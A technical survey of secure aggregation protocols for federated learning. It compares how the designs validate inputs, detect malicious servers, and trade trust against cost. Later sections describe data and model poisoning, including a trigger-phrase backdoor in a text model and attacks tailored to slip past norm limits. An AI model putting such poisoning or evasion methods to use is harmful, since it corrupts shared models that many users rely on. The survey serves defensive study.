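The usual defense is model hashing, in which clients send one another a hash of the model they received and stop if the hashes differ. Bell and colleagues say they can add this to ACORN directly. In Armadillo, clients could send their hashes to the decryptors, who would leave out any client whose hash differs from the majority's.

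TAPAS builds the comparison into the encryption. It encrypts inputs the same way as Armadillo, but clients can generate the public table A by hashing the model, so two clients with different models use different tables. If client 1 uses A′ and the decrypting server uses A, the term (A′ − A)s₁ stays in the decrypted result and hides the sum of the inputs, because that server doesn't have client 1's key s₁.

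Matching hashes show only that every client received the same model. A server can still send them all a model designed to make their updates reveal more than usual, although it then learns only the sum of those updates.

### Different keys for different clients

Clients exchange their hashes through the server, which could alter them. Signatures prevent this if clients know each other's public keys, but clients usually get those keys from the server too.

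A server that lies about public keys can break the masking itself. Suppose, working modulo 23, that client 1 has the private key 3 and the public key 2^3 = 8. The server picks the private key 6 and gives client 1 the public key 2^6 = 18, claiming that it belongs to client 2. Client 1 computes 18^3 = 13 as the secret it shares with client 2, and the server computes the same secret as 8^6 = 13. If the server does this for all of client 1's neighbours, it can calculate every pairwise mask and decrypt every share of the self seed.

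*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* describes a version of its system for malicious servers, in which the server must commit to the list of public keys with a Merkle tree, a structure that summarises a list in a single hash. With four keys, the server hashes each key, hashes the results together in pairs (1 with 2, and 3 with 4), and then hashes the two combined values to get the root. To show that key 3 is on the list, it sends the key, the hash of key 4 and the combined hash of keys 1 and 2. A client can then recompute the root and compare it with the one the server committed to. With 70 clients, the largest number in the EEG experiments, the server needs to send at most seven hashes along with the key.

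The server can't give two clients with the same root different keys for client 2 unless it finds two inputs with the same hash. But the clients need to be sure that their roots match, and the server could still build one consistent tree from keys it invented. The EEG system adds signed messages and acknowledgements to expose conflicting accounts of who took part. Someone other than the server still has to vouch for the keys, which is easier for a few dozen hospitals than for millions of phones. Bell and colleagues similarly assume for ACORN-detect that either the server behaves semi-honestly while it distributes the keys or a separate infrastructure certifies them.

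The EEG system makes no claim to stop malicious clients, so its safeguards complement ACORN's checks and don't replace them.

### A false sum

A malicious server can also collect honest updates and announce the wrong total. One version of the EEG system addresses this with a second party, called an auxiliary notary. The notary publishes a random seed, from which every client derives the same list of random numbers. Each client multiplies the entries of its update by these numbers, adds up the products and sends the result to the notary as a tag. The notary publishes the sum of the tags, and clients compare it with the tag of the total the server announced.

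Suppose the updates are (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 4), and the random numbers are 5 and 7. The tags are 19, 10 and 43, which add up to 72. The true sum, (6, 6), also gives 30 + 42 = 72. If the server announces (7, 6), the clients get 77 and reject that sum.

Because the seed is public, the server can look for a false sum that passes the check. In this example, (13, 1) passes, since 65 + 7 = 72. With a real update, the server can adjust many entries and has to satisfy only a few equations. The tags therefore catch errors and crude tampering, but a server that knows the random numbers can evade them. The notary could withhold the seed until the server has announced its sum, but clients would then have to stay online to compute their tags. The check also covers only the clients that the server lists as contributors, so the tags alone aren't enough to detect that it left someone out.

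Such checks are difficult to get right. VeriFL, an earlier protocol for verifying the server's sum, had a security flaw that Guo (2022) fixed with moderate changes.

Pedersen commitments don't have the problem with the public seed. As long as they are binding, a server that knows all the public elements still can't find and open a second sum that matches the clients' commitments. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* uses them to check both the sum and the server's decisions about which updates to exclude. Clients publish commitments to their updates, and the server excludes updates that point in an unusual direction. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it applied the exclusion rule and aggregated the remaining updates correctly.

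For example, suppose three clients send the updates (5, 0), (4, 3) and (−5, 0), which add up to (4, 3). The server compares the direction of each update with that of the sum using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. The results are 0.8, 1 and −0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the server must exclude client 3 and keep the other two. To exclude client 1, it would have to prove the false statement that 0.8 is below 0.5.

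The proofs hide which clients the server excluded and how many. This makes it harder for attackers to learn how close they can get to the threshold, but an honest client with unusual data also can't tell from the proofs that the server excluded it.

The scheme that offers this protection against false exclusion does not use secure aggregation. The server receives every update unmasked, along with the values that open its commitments, so the proofs hide the updates only from other clients and outside auditors.

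## How do the designs compare in trust, cost and use?

RoFL, ACORN and Armadillo all use one server to run the round. Other protocols split each input into shares and give them to parties who are unlikely to collude, so that nobody holds the whole vector. A malicious client in such a protocol can send shares that are inconsistent or that add up to a forbidden input.

### Prio: shares that always fit

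Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced in 2017, uses two or more servers. Suppose a client votes for the first of two categories, so its vector is (1, 0). Working modulo 11, it sends the share (7, 4) to one server and the share (5, 7) to the other. Each server sees only random numbers. Each server then adds up the shares from all clients and reveals only the total.

Additive shares can't be inconsistent, because any two vectors a client sends add up to exactly one vector, which is the client's input. Prio therefore doesn't need a commitment to tie the shares together, but the servers still have to check that the input is permitted.

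They do this with a secret-shared non-interactive proof, or SNIP, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe in detail because EIFFeL uses it too. The rule that x(x − 1) must be 0 for every entry x takes one multiplication per entry. The client builds a polynomial f whose values at 1 and 2 are its entries, and a polynomial g whose values there are the entries minus 1. For the vote (1, 0) these are

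f(t) = 2 − t, g(t) = 1 − t and h(t) = f(t) × g(t) = t² − 3t + 2.

The values of h at 1 and 2 are the two products, and both are 0. The client splits the coefficients of h between the servers. The client doesn't need to send f and g, because each server can calculate its shares of them from its shares of the vote.

The servers then choose a random point, say 4, and test whether f(4) × g(4) equals h(4). Since f(4) is −2 and g(4) is −3, both sides equal 6. A client that submits (6, 0) has to supply an h that is 0 at 1 and 2, so it might use the same h as before. But its f(4) is 10 and its g(4) is 9, so their product is 90, which is 2 modulo 11 rather than 6, and the test fails. This false proof would pass at only two of the eleven points, and real systems use a much larger modulus.

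Revealing f(4) and g(4) would leak information about the vote, so the client also gives the servers shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product. The servers reveal only f(4) − a and g(4) − b, which look random, and use these to compute their shares of f(4) × g(4).

The proof doesn't depend on discrete logarithms or any other problem being hard to solve, so the weaknesses announced in December 2026 can't help a client pass a false proof. They might still affect the encryption between clients and servers.

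Prio keeps the inputs private as long as one server keeps its shares secret, but the sum is correct only if every server follows the protocol. A server can add 3 to its total and raise the result by 3 undetected. Su and colleagues also say that if one server crashes, all the data are lost.

### ELSA and the servers that check each other

ELSA is a faster protocol for two servers. Each client splits every entry bit by bit into two shares, which differ wherever the entry has a 1. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, so a client can split it into 01 and 10. Two 2-bit shares cannot represent a number above 3, so the format enforces the limit on each entry.

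The servers can't add numbers in this form, so they first convert them using oblivious transfer, in which one party obtains one of two values without revealing which. The clients speed up the conversion by supplying some of the random data in advance. The servers check this data together with the inputs and reject any that fail.

ELSA keeps an honest client's input private even if one server is malicious, but it doesn't protect the sum from that server. Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, in *AlphaFL*, call ELSA's malicious security incomplete for this reason. Their protocol adds a tag to every shared number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key that neither server knows in full.

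Suppose two servers work modulo 11 and hold 1 and 3 as shares of the key 4. A client splits the input 3 into 7 and 7. The tag is the key times the input, which is 12, or 1 modulo 11, and the client splits it into 9 and 3. The second server then changes its input share from 7 to 10, which raises the input to 6. To check the input, each server subtracts the claimed value times its key share from its tag share. The first server gets 9 − 6 = 3 and the second gets 3 − 18 = −15, or 7 modulo 11. The results add up to 10 instead of 0, so the check fails. To pass, the second server would have to raise its tag share by three times the key, but it knows only its own share of the key.

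Each server commits to its result with a hash before seeing the other's. Otherwise, the second server could send −3 to pass the check. In practice, the servers check totals and random combinations, so they don't have to reveal individual inputs.

In the faster version of AlphaFL, the client computes the tags and therefore knows the key. If it shares the key with a server, that server can forge tags. A slower version protects against such collusion. In both versions, one honest server is enough to detect a false sum, but the round then ends without a result.

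SCIF can finish the round despite malicious servers, as long as they are fewer than a third of the total. With four servers, a client splits its input into four pieces and sends each piece to three of them, so every server lacks one piece. If a server reports a wrong value for a piece, the other two holders' values match and form a majority. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of servers. Ten servers, of which three may be malicious, require 120 pieces, and each server holds 84. The client also has to commit to its input and prove to every server that the pieces match it.

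### EIFFeL: clients as verifiers

EIFFeL needs only one server because the clients check one another's proofs. Each round has four steps, and all messages go through a public bulletin board, where nobody can alter them once they are posted.

1. Each client posts a public key. The server posts the rule for valid updates, which can be any formula built from additions and multiplications.
2. Each client splits its update and a SNIP proof into Shamir shares, one per client, and posts them in encrypted form. It also posts Feldman commitments so that the others can check their shares.
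3. Each client checks the shares it received and flags any sender whose shares are false. From the remaining shares, it computes a short summary of every proof. The server combines the summaries, corrects errors in them, and removes clients whose proofs fail.
4. Each client adds up its shares of the remaining updates and sends the total to the server, which rebuilds the sum.

A malicious client could flag an honest one, so the server has to judge the flags. Suppose there are ten clients and at most two are malicious. If three clients flag the same sender, at least one of them is honest, so the server removes the sender. If only one or two do, the sender has to publish the disputed shares, and anyone can check them against the commitments. If the shares match, the clients that complained have to use them. Otherwise the server removes the sender. An honest sender's update stays private because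 only malicious clients would flag it. At most two of its shares become public, the malicious clients already knew them, and rebuilding the update takes three.

EIFFeL requires fewer than a third of the clients to be malicious. Within that limit, the updates stay private even if the server is malicious too. The validity check is reliable only if the server is honest, but even a dishonest server can't drop a valid update unnoticed, because a wrongly excluded client can point to the summaries on the board, and the honest clients then abandon the round.

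The Feldman commitments seem to undermine this privacy. In their standard form, they hide a secret only if nobody can guess it, and here anyone who reads the board could guess the secrets, which are the entries of an update. The prototype also calculates with 56-bit numbers, and in a group of matching size, a laptop can find a discrete logarithm in about 2^28 steps. Pedersen's version of checkable shares, in a larger group, would avoid both problems.

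### TAPAS: two unequal servers

In Prio and ELSA, both servers process every entry of every vector. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou designed TAPAS so that only one server has to. The client encrypts its vector as in Armadillo and sends the result to the main server. It sends the short key to a second server, which adds up all clients' keys and passes on only the total.

A client might encrypt its vector with one key and send the second server a different one. To prevent this, the protocol requires each client to give the main server a Pedersen commitment to its key and a proof that it encrypted a permitted vector with that key. The client also sends the key and the blinding value to the second server, which recomputes the commitment and sends a hash of it to the main server. The main server checks that this matches the hash of the commitment it received from the client.

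Suppose, in the toy group with g = 2 and h = 3, that client 3 has the key 3 and the blinding value 6, so its commitment is 13. If it sends the second server the key 4 instead, that server computes 2^4 × 3^6 ≡ 16 × 16 = 256 ≡ 3 (mod 23). The hashes of 3 and 13 differ, so the main server can detect that the two keys don't match.

The main server can use the same commitments to detect a second server that lies about the total. The second server must report the sum of the keys and the sum of the blinding values, and the main server checks that a commitment to these sums equals the product of the clients' commitments.

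Privacy depends on the two servers not colluding, because the main server could read every vector if it had the individual keys. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou argue that such a pair is easier to set up than two equal servers, since a laptop or a cheap rented machine can do the second server's work. Their cost table only partly supports this. In the version that uses Bulletproofs and resists malicious servers, the second server's computing time still grows with the length of the vectors, although the amount of data it receives does not.

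TAPAS also has a version that avoids discrete logarithms by using only lattices. Its proofs are less exact, so a client can exceed the limit on its entries by some factor. Lattice proofs are also easy to get wrong. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou found that LZKSA, a recent lattice proof for secure aggregation, lets numbers wrap around, so a client can hide an input of any size.

### Checking inputs without a proof

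All of these designs require the client to send a proof or material that the servers must verify. *Aion* (Liu, Jia et al., 2025) avoids both by limiting the mask. Each client adds a single mask to its update, and the mask must stay within a set range. The aggregators, a small group of servers or selected clients, measure the length of the masked vector and reject it if it is too long.

The masks come from a function F whose outputs add up like its inputs, apart from small rounding errors:

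F(m₁, r) + F(m₂, r) ≈ F(m₁ + m₂, r),

where m₁ and m₂ are two clients' secrets and r is the round number. Each client splits its secret among the aggregators once and can then use it in every round. The aggregators add up their shares, rebuild the total secret and remove the total mask. Feldman commitments let them recognise a false share, both from a client and from another aggregator. Since the commitments multiply, one check covers a whole total.

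The limit on mask length creates a trade-off between privacy and validation. If honest updates have a length of at most B and masks a length of at most M, the aggregators must accept masked vectors up to B + M. A malicious client can send a vector of that length in the opposite direction to its mask, so its contribution can be as long as B + 2M once the aggregators subtract the mask. If M is a tenth of B, the client can exceed B by only 20 percent, but the aggregators can see every honest update almost unmasked. If M is 1,000 times B, honest updates are well hidden, but a malicious client can contribute a vector 2,001 times the permitted length.

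Liu and colleagues keep the mask below a set percentage of the model, which gives up privacy to get a tight limit. An ordinary mask makes every masked value equally likely, but a mask of at most 0.03 on an entry of 0.30 leaves a number between 0.27 and 0.33, which is close to the original entry. Zero-knowledge proofs take time, but they let a protocol use full-sized masks and still enforce a strict limit.

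Reusing the secrets is also risky. Suppose the aggregators learn the total secret of clients 1 and 2 in one round, of clients 1 and 3 in the next, and of clients 2 and 3 in a third. They can then solve for all three secrets and remove every mask. *Aion* picks clients at random each round, but this only delays the problem, because training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds and each gives the aggregators another equation. Liu and colleagues offer an option in which the aggregators rebuild only the total mask, not the total secret, and this looks necessary for long training runs.

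### Whom each design requires you to trust

| Design | Who holds the shares | What exposes false shares | Inputs stay private if | The sum is correct if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | Two or more servers | Nothing needed, since any shares fit | One server doesn't collude | Every server follows the protocol |
| ELSA | Two servers | Joint checks by the servers | One server is honest | Both servers follow the protocol |
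| AlphaFL | Two servers | Tags under a shared key | One server is honest | One server is honest, or the round stops |
| SCIF | Four or more servers | Hashes, and proofs about a commitment | Under a third of servers are malicious | Under a third of servers are malicious |
| EIFFeL | The clients | Feldman commitments | Under a third of clients are malicious | The server is honest as well |
| TAPAS, malicious version | Two unequal servers | Pedersen or lattice commitments | One server is honest | One server is honest, or the round stops |
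| Aion | A group of aggregators | Feldman commitments | Few aggregators collude and masks are large | Few aggregators are malicious |

A design needs commitments if a sender could give two parties contradictory values. Prio doesn't need them because its shares have no redundancy, which is also why it can't tolerate the loss of a server.

### How much the clients have to send

Bell and colleagues compare how much data each client sends and receives in the single-server designs. For this comparison, they assume that each entry is limited to 2^32 divided by the number of clients, that the server is semi-honest, and that the fraction of clients that are malicious equals the fraction that drop out.

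| | 100 clients, 10,000 entries, 5% malicious | 1,000 clients, 2^18 entries, 5% malicious | 1,000 clients, 2^18 entries, a third malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector in the clear | 31 KB | 705 KB | 705 KB |
| Sparse-graph protocol, no checks | 45 KB | 1,030 KB | 1,062 KB |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB | 1,064 KB |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB | 14 MB |
| RoFL | over 2 MB (extrapolated) | over 51 MB | over 51 MB |
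| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB (extrapolated) | Not possible |

The checks in ACORN-detect add only 2 KB. Most of the increase over the bare vector comes from masking, which uses 32 bits per entry instead of about 22 so that the sum doesn't wrap around. ACORN-robust needs about another 320 KB to remove cheaters when 5 percent of clients are malicious, regardless of the vector's length. If a third are malicious, each client needs many more neighbours, and the total rises to 14 MB.

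RoFL sends so much data because it commits to each entry separately. Its figures leave out the traffic for agreeing on masks, which Bell and colleagues think is small.

The 240 GB for EIFFeL is an extrapolation, but it follows from the design. Every client sends shares of its whole vector to every other client, and each share comes with commitments whose number grows with the number of malicious clients. If a fixed percentage of clients is malicious, ten times as many clients means a hundred times as much data. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues themselves measured 132 MB for vectors of 10,000 entries and 100 clients, 10 percent of them malicious, which is roughly consistent with the 94 MB at 5 percent.

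Bell and colleagues disagree with Ma and colleagues about how each client's traffic and computing time grow in RoFL. For n clients and vectors of ℓ entries, Bell and colleagues give ℓ + n for traffic and ℓn for computing time, while Ma and colleagues give ℓ + log n and ℓ log n. The figures from Bell and colleagues fit a protocol in which every client shares a mask with every other. Those from Ma and colleagues fit the sparse-graph protocol and are probably right, because Lycklama and colleagues build RoFL on that protocol. For long vectors, the two traffic estimates are almost the same because ℓ is much larger than n.

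Ma and colleagues also contradict themselves about EIFFeL. They list it as robust in their comparison table but count it among the protocols that may abort when they discuss related work. The table agrees with a theorem by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, which guarantees a sum when the server is honest and fewer than a third of the clients are malicious.

### How long the proofs take

ACORN-detect saves bandwidth but takes a lot of computing. Bell and colleagues ran it on a single thread of a laptop with a 3 GHz Intel processor. With 500 clients and 2^18 entries of 16 bits, a client took 76 seconds and the server 143 seconds. With 2^20 entries, a client took almost five minutes, and the server ran out of memory while verifying the proofs. A Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower than the laptop. The proofs are easier when entries can only be 0 or 1, so a client with 2^20 of them took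 72 seconds.

Bell and colleagues then trained four models with and without the proofs. The times below are for one client in one round and include training.

| Task | Parameters | Without proofs | With a proof of the vector's length | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19,000 | 1.19 s | 6.65 s | 5.5 times |
| Small image model (CIFAR-10) | 62,000 | 0.86 s | 18.81 s | 21 times |
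| Larger image model (CIFAR-10) | 273,000 | 20.91 s | 100.33 s | 4.8 times |
| Text (Shakespeare) | 818,000 | 284.64 s | 519.92 s | 1.8 times |

Proofs that limit each entry took slightly less time. The factors range from 1.8 to 21 because training time varies, while the proof takes about 0.29 milliseconds per parameter in every row. The small image model trains in under a second, so an extra 18 seconds is a large increase, while the text model trains for almost five minutes. The added time could be more acceptable on a phone that already spends minutes on training than on one used only to fill in a short survey. The proofs added at most 5 percent to bandwidth in all four tasks.

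Masking with lattices makes ACORN much faster when inputs are not checked. For 10,000 clients with 2^20 entries each and a tenth of the clients missing, the server recovered the sum in 10 seconds instead of 1,650. With the checks, each client must also prove that its random errors are small, which increased the time to make the proofs from 19 seconds to 26 for 2^16 entries of 16 bits.

EIFFeL's times come from two Amazon servers, one in Ohio and one in Oregon. With 100 clients, 10 percent of them malicious, a client needed 1.3 seconds for an update with 1,000 entries and about 11 seconds for one with 10,000. A whole round with 1,000 entries took 2.4 seconds. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report the same time for training a digit classifier with 60,000 parameters, which they achieve by first compressing its updates to 1,000 entries. Without compression, the traffic per client would rise from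 13 MB to roughly 800 MB.

### Why the number of rounds matters

Bell and colleagues didn't implement ACORN-robust, so to compare it with Armadillo, Ma and colleagues counted its operations and timed equivalent ones on an Apple M4 computer. By this estimate, an Armadillo client computes for about 1.6 times as long as an ACORN-robust client, mainly because it must also prove that its encryption errors are small. With about 2^14 entries, the Armadillo client takes 15 seconds.

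Armadillo makes up for this by finishing in three rounds, while ACORN-robust usually needs 9 to 13. If both can lose a tenth of their clients in total before they fail, Armadillo can lose 3.3 percent in each round, but a protocol with nine rounds can lose only 1.1 percent. To lose fewer clients per round, the server has to wait longer for slow phones. In a simulation with 1,000 clients, the wait needed per round was 12 seconds for Armadillo and 22.5 to 25.5 seconds for ACORN-robust.

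The latest version of Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds in total, and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds. The ACORN-robust figures omit its server's computing time, so the real gap would be wider. However, no phones took part. The delays come from a model of network traffic, and the waiting times assume that each round loses the same share of clients.

The comparison also uses short and coarse vectors. Ma and colleagues test vectors of up to about 2^14 entries, and each entry is a whole number from −6 to 6 so that the sum over 5,000 clients fits in 16 bits. ACORN's benchmarks allow 65,536 values per entry. Armadillo uses 32 bytes for every entry, while ACORN packs about ten 16-bit entries into the same space. For 2^14 entries, an Armadillo client sends 660 KB, compared with 54 KB for ACORN-detect and probably around 370 KB for ACORN-robust. For 2^18 entries, Armadillo's encrypted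 vector alone would take more than 8 MB. Armadillo's speed advantage is therefore convincing for small models, and Ma and colleagues say that very large ones are out of scope.

The decryptors do little extra work. Each receives 224 bytes per client and needs 0.08 seconds to check the shares of 1,000 clients. The server in ACORN-robust would spend about 40 seconds on the Feldman commitments alone.

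### Several servers

With several servers, clients can send one message and disconnect. In SCIF, with 500 clients and 10,000 entries each, a client computes for less than 10 seconds and sends slightly more than 2 MB. The servers need less than 40 seconds and exchange about 200 MB. If up to 40 percent of the clients are malicious, the servers have to correct shares, but they still finish in under 90 seconds.

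Other teams report their speed relative to earlier protocols. To detect a server that falsifies the sum, AlphaFL takes 25 to 79 percent longer than ELSA, though it sends less data. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou report that TAPAS is 93 times as fast as Prio and 17.5 times as fast as ELSA for 2^18 entries. Liu and colleagues report that Aion, with 4,096 clients and eight aggregators, is 564 times as fast as Flamingo, partly because Aion's clients use a single mask and share their secrets only once. Flamingo doesn't validate inputs. The teams used different machines, vectors and security guarantees, so these ratios can't be multiplied to rank the systems.

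### What is in use

Prio is the best-documented case of input validation in practice. Su and colleagues name Apple, Google, Mozilla and the non-profit ISRG among the organisations that have deployed it. A typical use is telemetry, such as counting how many devices ran into a certain error. The vectors are short and the entries are often 0 or 1, so the proofs add little overhead. Each device sends its shares once and can then go offline.

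Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou wrote in 2026 that the IETF, which sets internet standards, was actively considering Prio for standardisation. The work has two main parts: the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, which defines the messages between clients and servers, and a companion document on Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions, which defines the proofs and a newer form of Prio called Prio3. A common standard makes it easier for a company to have an independent organisation run the second server.

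Neither of the two single-server masking protocols behind Google's keyboard includes a proof about the hidden vector. The secure hardware in the newer protocol that Gascón and Raykova describe restricts what the company can do with the data, but it doesn't by itself stop a phone from submitting a false update. Most of ACORN's designers worked at Google, but its published results come from a prototype, as do those for EIFFeL and Armadillo.

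So a company that uses both kinds of system may validate a device's telemetry but not its contribution to a model. One reason is the length of the vectors, and another is that a second server needs an independent operator. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of Meta training a model on its own users' data. If the two servers split the work equally, another company would have to do half of it for a model it has no interest in, which they consider unrealistic. TAPAS reduces the other company's work, but Meta would still have to find an operator that its users trust not to hand over the keys.

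## What harm can a client still do after passing every check?

A client that passes every check can still misreport its input within the permitted range, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. If each of a million entries may be any integer from −6 to 6, the checks allow 13^1,000,000 vectors, and some of them are harmful. The commitments and proofs show that a client sent one well-formed vector within bounds, but not that the vector came from training on real data.

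In data poisoning, a client follows the training instructions but uses false data, such as pictures of 7s labelled as 1s. In model poisoning, the client chooses the numbers in the update directly, which gives it more power because some updates can't result from any training data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1. A client that writes its own update can send a gradient of 5, which no data could produce.

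### Lower accuracy or a backdoor

An untargeted attack makes the model worse on all inputs, while a backdoor affects only certain inputs. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) describe a backdoor that makes a text model suggest a particular restaurant whenever someone types "my favorite restaurant is". They consider backdoors harder to detect, because the model still does well on ordinary tests and the server doesn't know which inputs to try.

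Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a small untargeted attack can also go unnoticed for a long time. A company whose model is right 80 percent of the time may not know that it could have reached 85 percent. A competitor could profit from this gap without causing a visible failure.

### What a limit on length achieves

If a round has n clients with equal weights and no update may be longer than M, one client can move the averaged model by at most M/n. This limit prevents model replacement in a single round, because that attack relies on a greatly enlarged update. With 30 clients and a limit of 3, one attacker can move the model by at most 0.1 per round.

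Sun and colleagues tested limits on update length using EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each. In each round, 30 clients trained a small image classifier. The attacker controlled one of them and tried to plant a backdoor that made the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, at least nine out of ten honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the model's other answers. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but it helped when combined with a little random noise.

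The attack was less successful when fewer than 1 percent of the clients were malicious. It also became harder when the attacker targeted more people's handwriting, partly because honest clients had correctly labelled 7s in the same handwriting and their updates counteracted the attack.

The attacker in these tests always trained a backdoored model close to the current one, then enlarged the difference up to the limit. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who plans over several rounds, or who searches directly for the worst permitted update, might do better.

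### Inputs that few honest clients have

According to the summary in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), Lycklama and colleagues later found that moderate limits work against both single and sustained attacks, but less well when the backdoor concerns inputs that are rare in the training data.

A client that passes every check can still plant a backdoor, probably because honest clients don't undo the damage. An attacker who moves the model by 0.1 in the same direction for 100 rounds moves it by 10 if nothing pushes it back. If the backdoor affects ordinary images of the digit 7, many honest clients have examples that push the model back. *No Vandalism* tests backdoors for 7s with a horizontal bar and for Southwest Airlines planes, which few honest clients are likely to have in their data.

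### How many clients the attacker controls

Shejwalkar and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming that attackers control 20 to 50 percent of the clients. A quarter of the roughly one billion installations of Google's keyboard would be 250 million phones. They consider 0.1 percent realistic for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning, which requires the attacker to break into each device. Their tests cover only untargeted attacks. With plain averaging and no limit on length, they measured these accuracies:

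| Data | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That seems generous, since they also call a drop in accuracy from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent significant for a company. When 0.01 percent of clients are malicious, only about 1 in 200 rounds of 50 clients includes an attacker, yet accuracy on handwriting still fell by ten points. Their evidence for limiting the length of updates is stronger. When the server used such a limit or a more elaborate defence, attacks by 1 percent of the clients usually reduced accuracy by less than one point. The simple limit protected the model as well as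 the more elaborate defences did.

The cost of an attack depends on the size of the service. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25. At that price, 0.01 percent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, but 1 percent of an app's 100,000 users would cost only $25,000. Fake accounts could be cheaper. They assume that the service keeps fake accounts out, and argue that a company with millions of them should fix that before it deploys federated learning. Their results therefore depend on how well the company screens devices. Commitments can't screen out fake clients, because a fake client can pass the proofs as easily as a real one.

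Clients who pass every check can still collude to push the sum in one direction. Suppose a round has 100 clients, each update's length is limited to 3, and ten attackers all send the same vector of length 3. Their sum has length 30, whereas a single attacker would contribute only 3. If the 90 honest updates have length 2 and point in unrelated directions, their sum has a typical length of 2 × √90, or about 19, so the ten attackers outweigh them. This comparison is rough because honest updates partly agree, especially early in training, which makes their sum longer.

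### Attacks designed for the check

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested EIFFeL with seven attacks. In three, malicious clients reversed their updates, enlarged them or added noise. In two more, they used knowledge of all the honest updates to move their own as far away as possible without standing out. The last two were backdoors that made the model classify 7s as 1s or green cars as birds. Malicious clients made up 10 percent of the total for most attacks and 5 percent for the backdoors.

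EIFFeL tested four checks: a limit on length, a limit on the distance from a reference update, and two tests of direction. The thresholds were set with 10,000 training images treated as public. On digits and pictures of clothing, the checks worked about as well as they would on unmasked updates. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by about 7 percent because EIFFeL had to compress updates from 273,000 entries to 10,000.

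These attackers didn't tailor their updates to the check. In *SLVR*, Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) tested attackers who knew the check and searched for the most harmful update that would pass it. The table shows the model's accuracy after 500 rounds with 10 of 100 clients malicious.

| Check | CIFAR-10, standard attacks | CIFAR-10, tailored attack | MNIST, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
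| Length, limit based on the median client | 78–79% | 21.8% | 88.3% |
| Length, limit based on public data | 78–80% | 12.2% | 45.4% |
| Distance from a reference update | 77–80% | 29.1% | 96.5% |
| Direction | 77–78% | 22.1% | 86.3% |
| SLVR | 77–78% | 73.3% | 97.4% |

Under the tailored attack, a model protected by a limit based on public data was barely more accurate on CIFAR-10 than random guessing, which would be right 10 percent of the time because the dataset has ten classes of image.

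These results don't contradict those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who tested limits with at most 1 percent malicious clients. A phone keyboard with good device screening resembles their setting, while a group of 100 organisations with ten compromised members resembles Choi's. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards may make members harder to compromise, but they don't strengthen the limit itself.

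### Choosing the limit

Sun and colleagues chose a length limit of 3 after seeing that most honest updates were shorter than 2. They offer no general method for a server that receives only masked updates. Such a server can estimate a suitable limit from public data, but the limit may stop being suitable if the clients' data changes.

Choi and colleagues simulated such a change, starting with 100 clients who had handwritten digits from MNIST. At regular intervals, either 20 of them switched to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, or 20 new clients joined with SVHN data. Training on the photographs produced much longer updates, and the limits based on public MNIST images excluded all of them. A limit based on the median client had a similar problem. The operator could raise the limit, but this would also allow longer malicious updates.

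An honest client that knows the limit on update size can shrink its update to stay in the round, but the update then has less influence, which can help an attacker. In the *No Vandalism* experiments, shrinking the honest updates made the poisoned ones relatively larger and so made the backdoor more effective.

All these experiments trained fairly small classifiers. Limits may behave differently when clients fine-tune a large language model, which they often do with adapters. Each client trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product BA to a much larger weight matrix. Limiting the norms of A and B restricts that product only indirectly, since a client that doubles both makes the product four times as large. An operator therefore can't simply reuse a limit that worked for an image classifier.

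### SLVR: other clients' data as a test

SLVR checks whether an update improves the model on other clients' data. Each client splits its update and a few of its training examples into shares and sends them to a small group of servers. The servers run the check on the shares, without access to the update or the examples themselves.

For each client, the servers draw a committee of 2m + 1 clients, where m is the number of malicious clients they want to tolerate. With m = 10, the committee has 21 members. The servers then score the client's update by how much it changes the model's accuracy on each member's examples. If the current model gets 7 of a member's 10 examples right and the updated one gets 8, the score is 0.1. The servers discard the five highest and five lowest of the 21 scores and average the other 11. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, a committee has about two malicious members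 on average, so discarding the extremes usually removes their false scores.

The servers keep the 90 clients with the best averages and apply a length limit based on the median. They check the updates themselves, so the clients don't prove anything about them. Only the final sum becomes known, not the results of the checks.

In exchange, clients must send shares of their raw training examples, which ordinary secure aggregation does not require. The prototype uses three servers, and any two of them could combine their shares to read the examples.

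SLVR always drops 10 of 100 clients, even if all 100 are honest. A client whose data resemble nobody else's is likely to be dropped. In the house-number experiment, the model did adapt to the new photographs, because clients who had them also supplied test examples. However, Choi and colleagues had turned off the limit on length here, so the experiment doesn't show that the full system can adapt to new data while resisting attacks.

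The measured attacks were meant to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs might not change a client's score, because the committee members may all lack such an input among their ten examples each.

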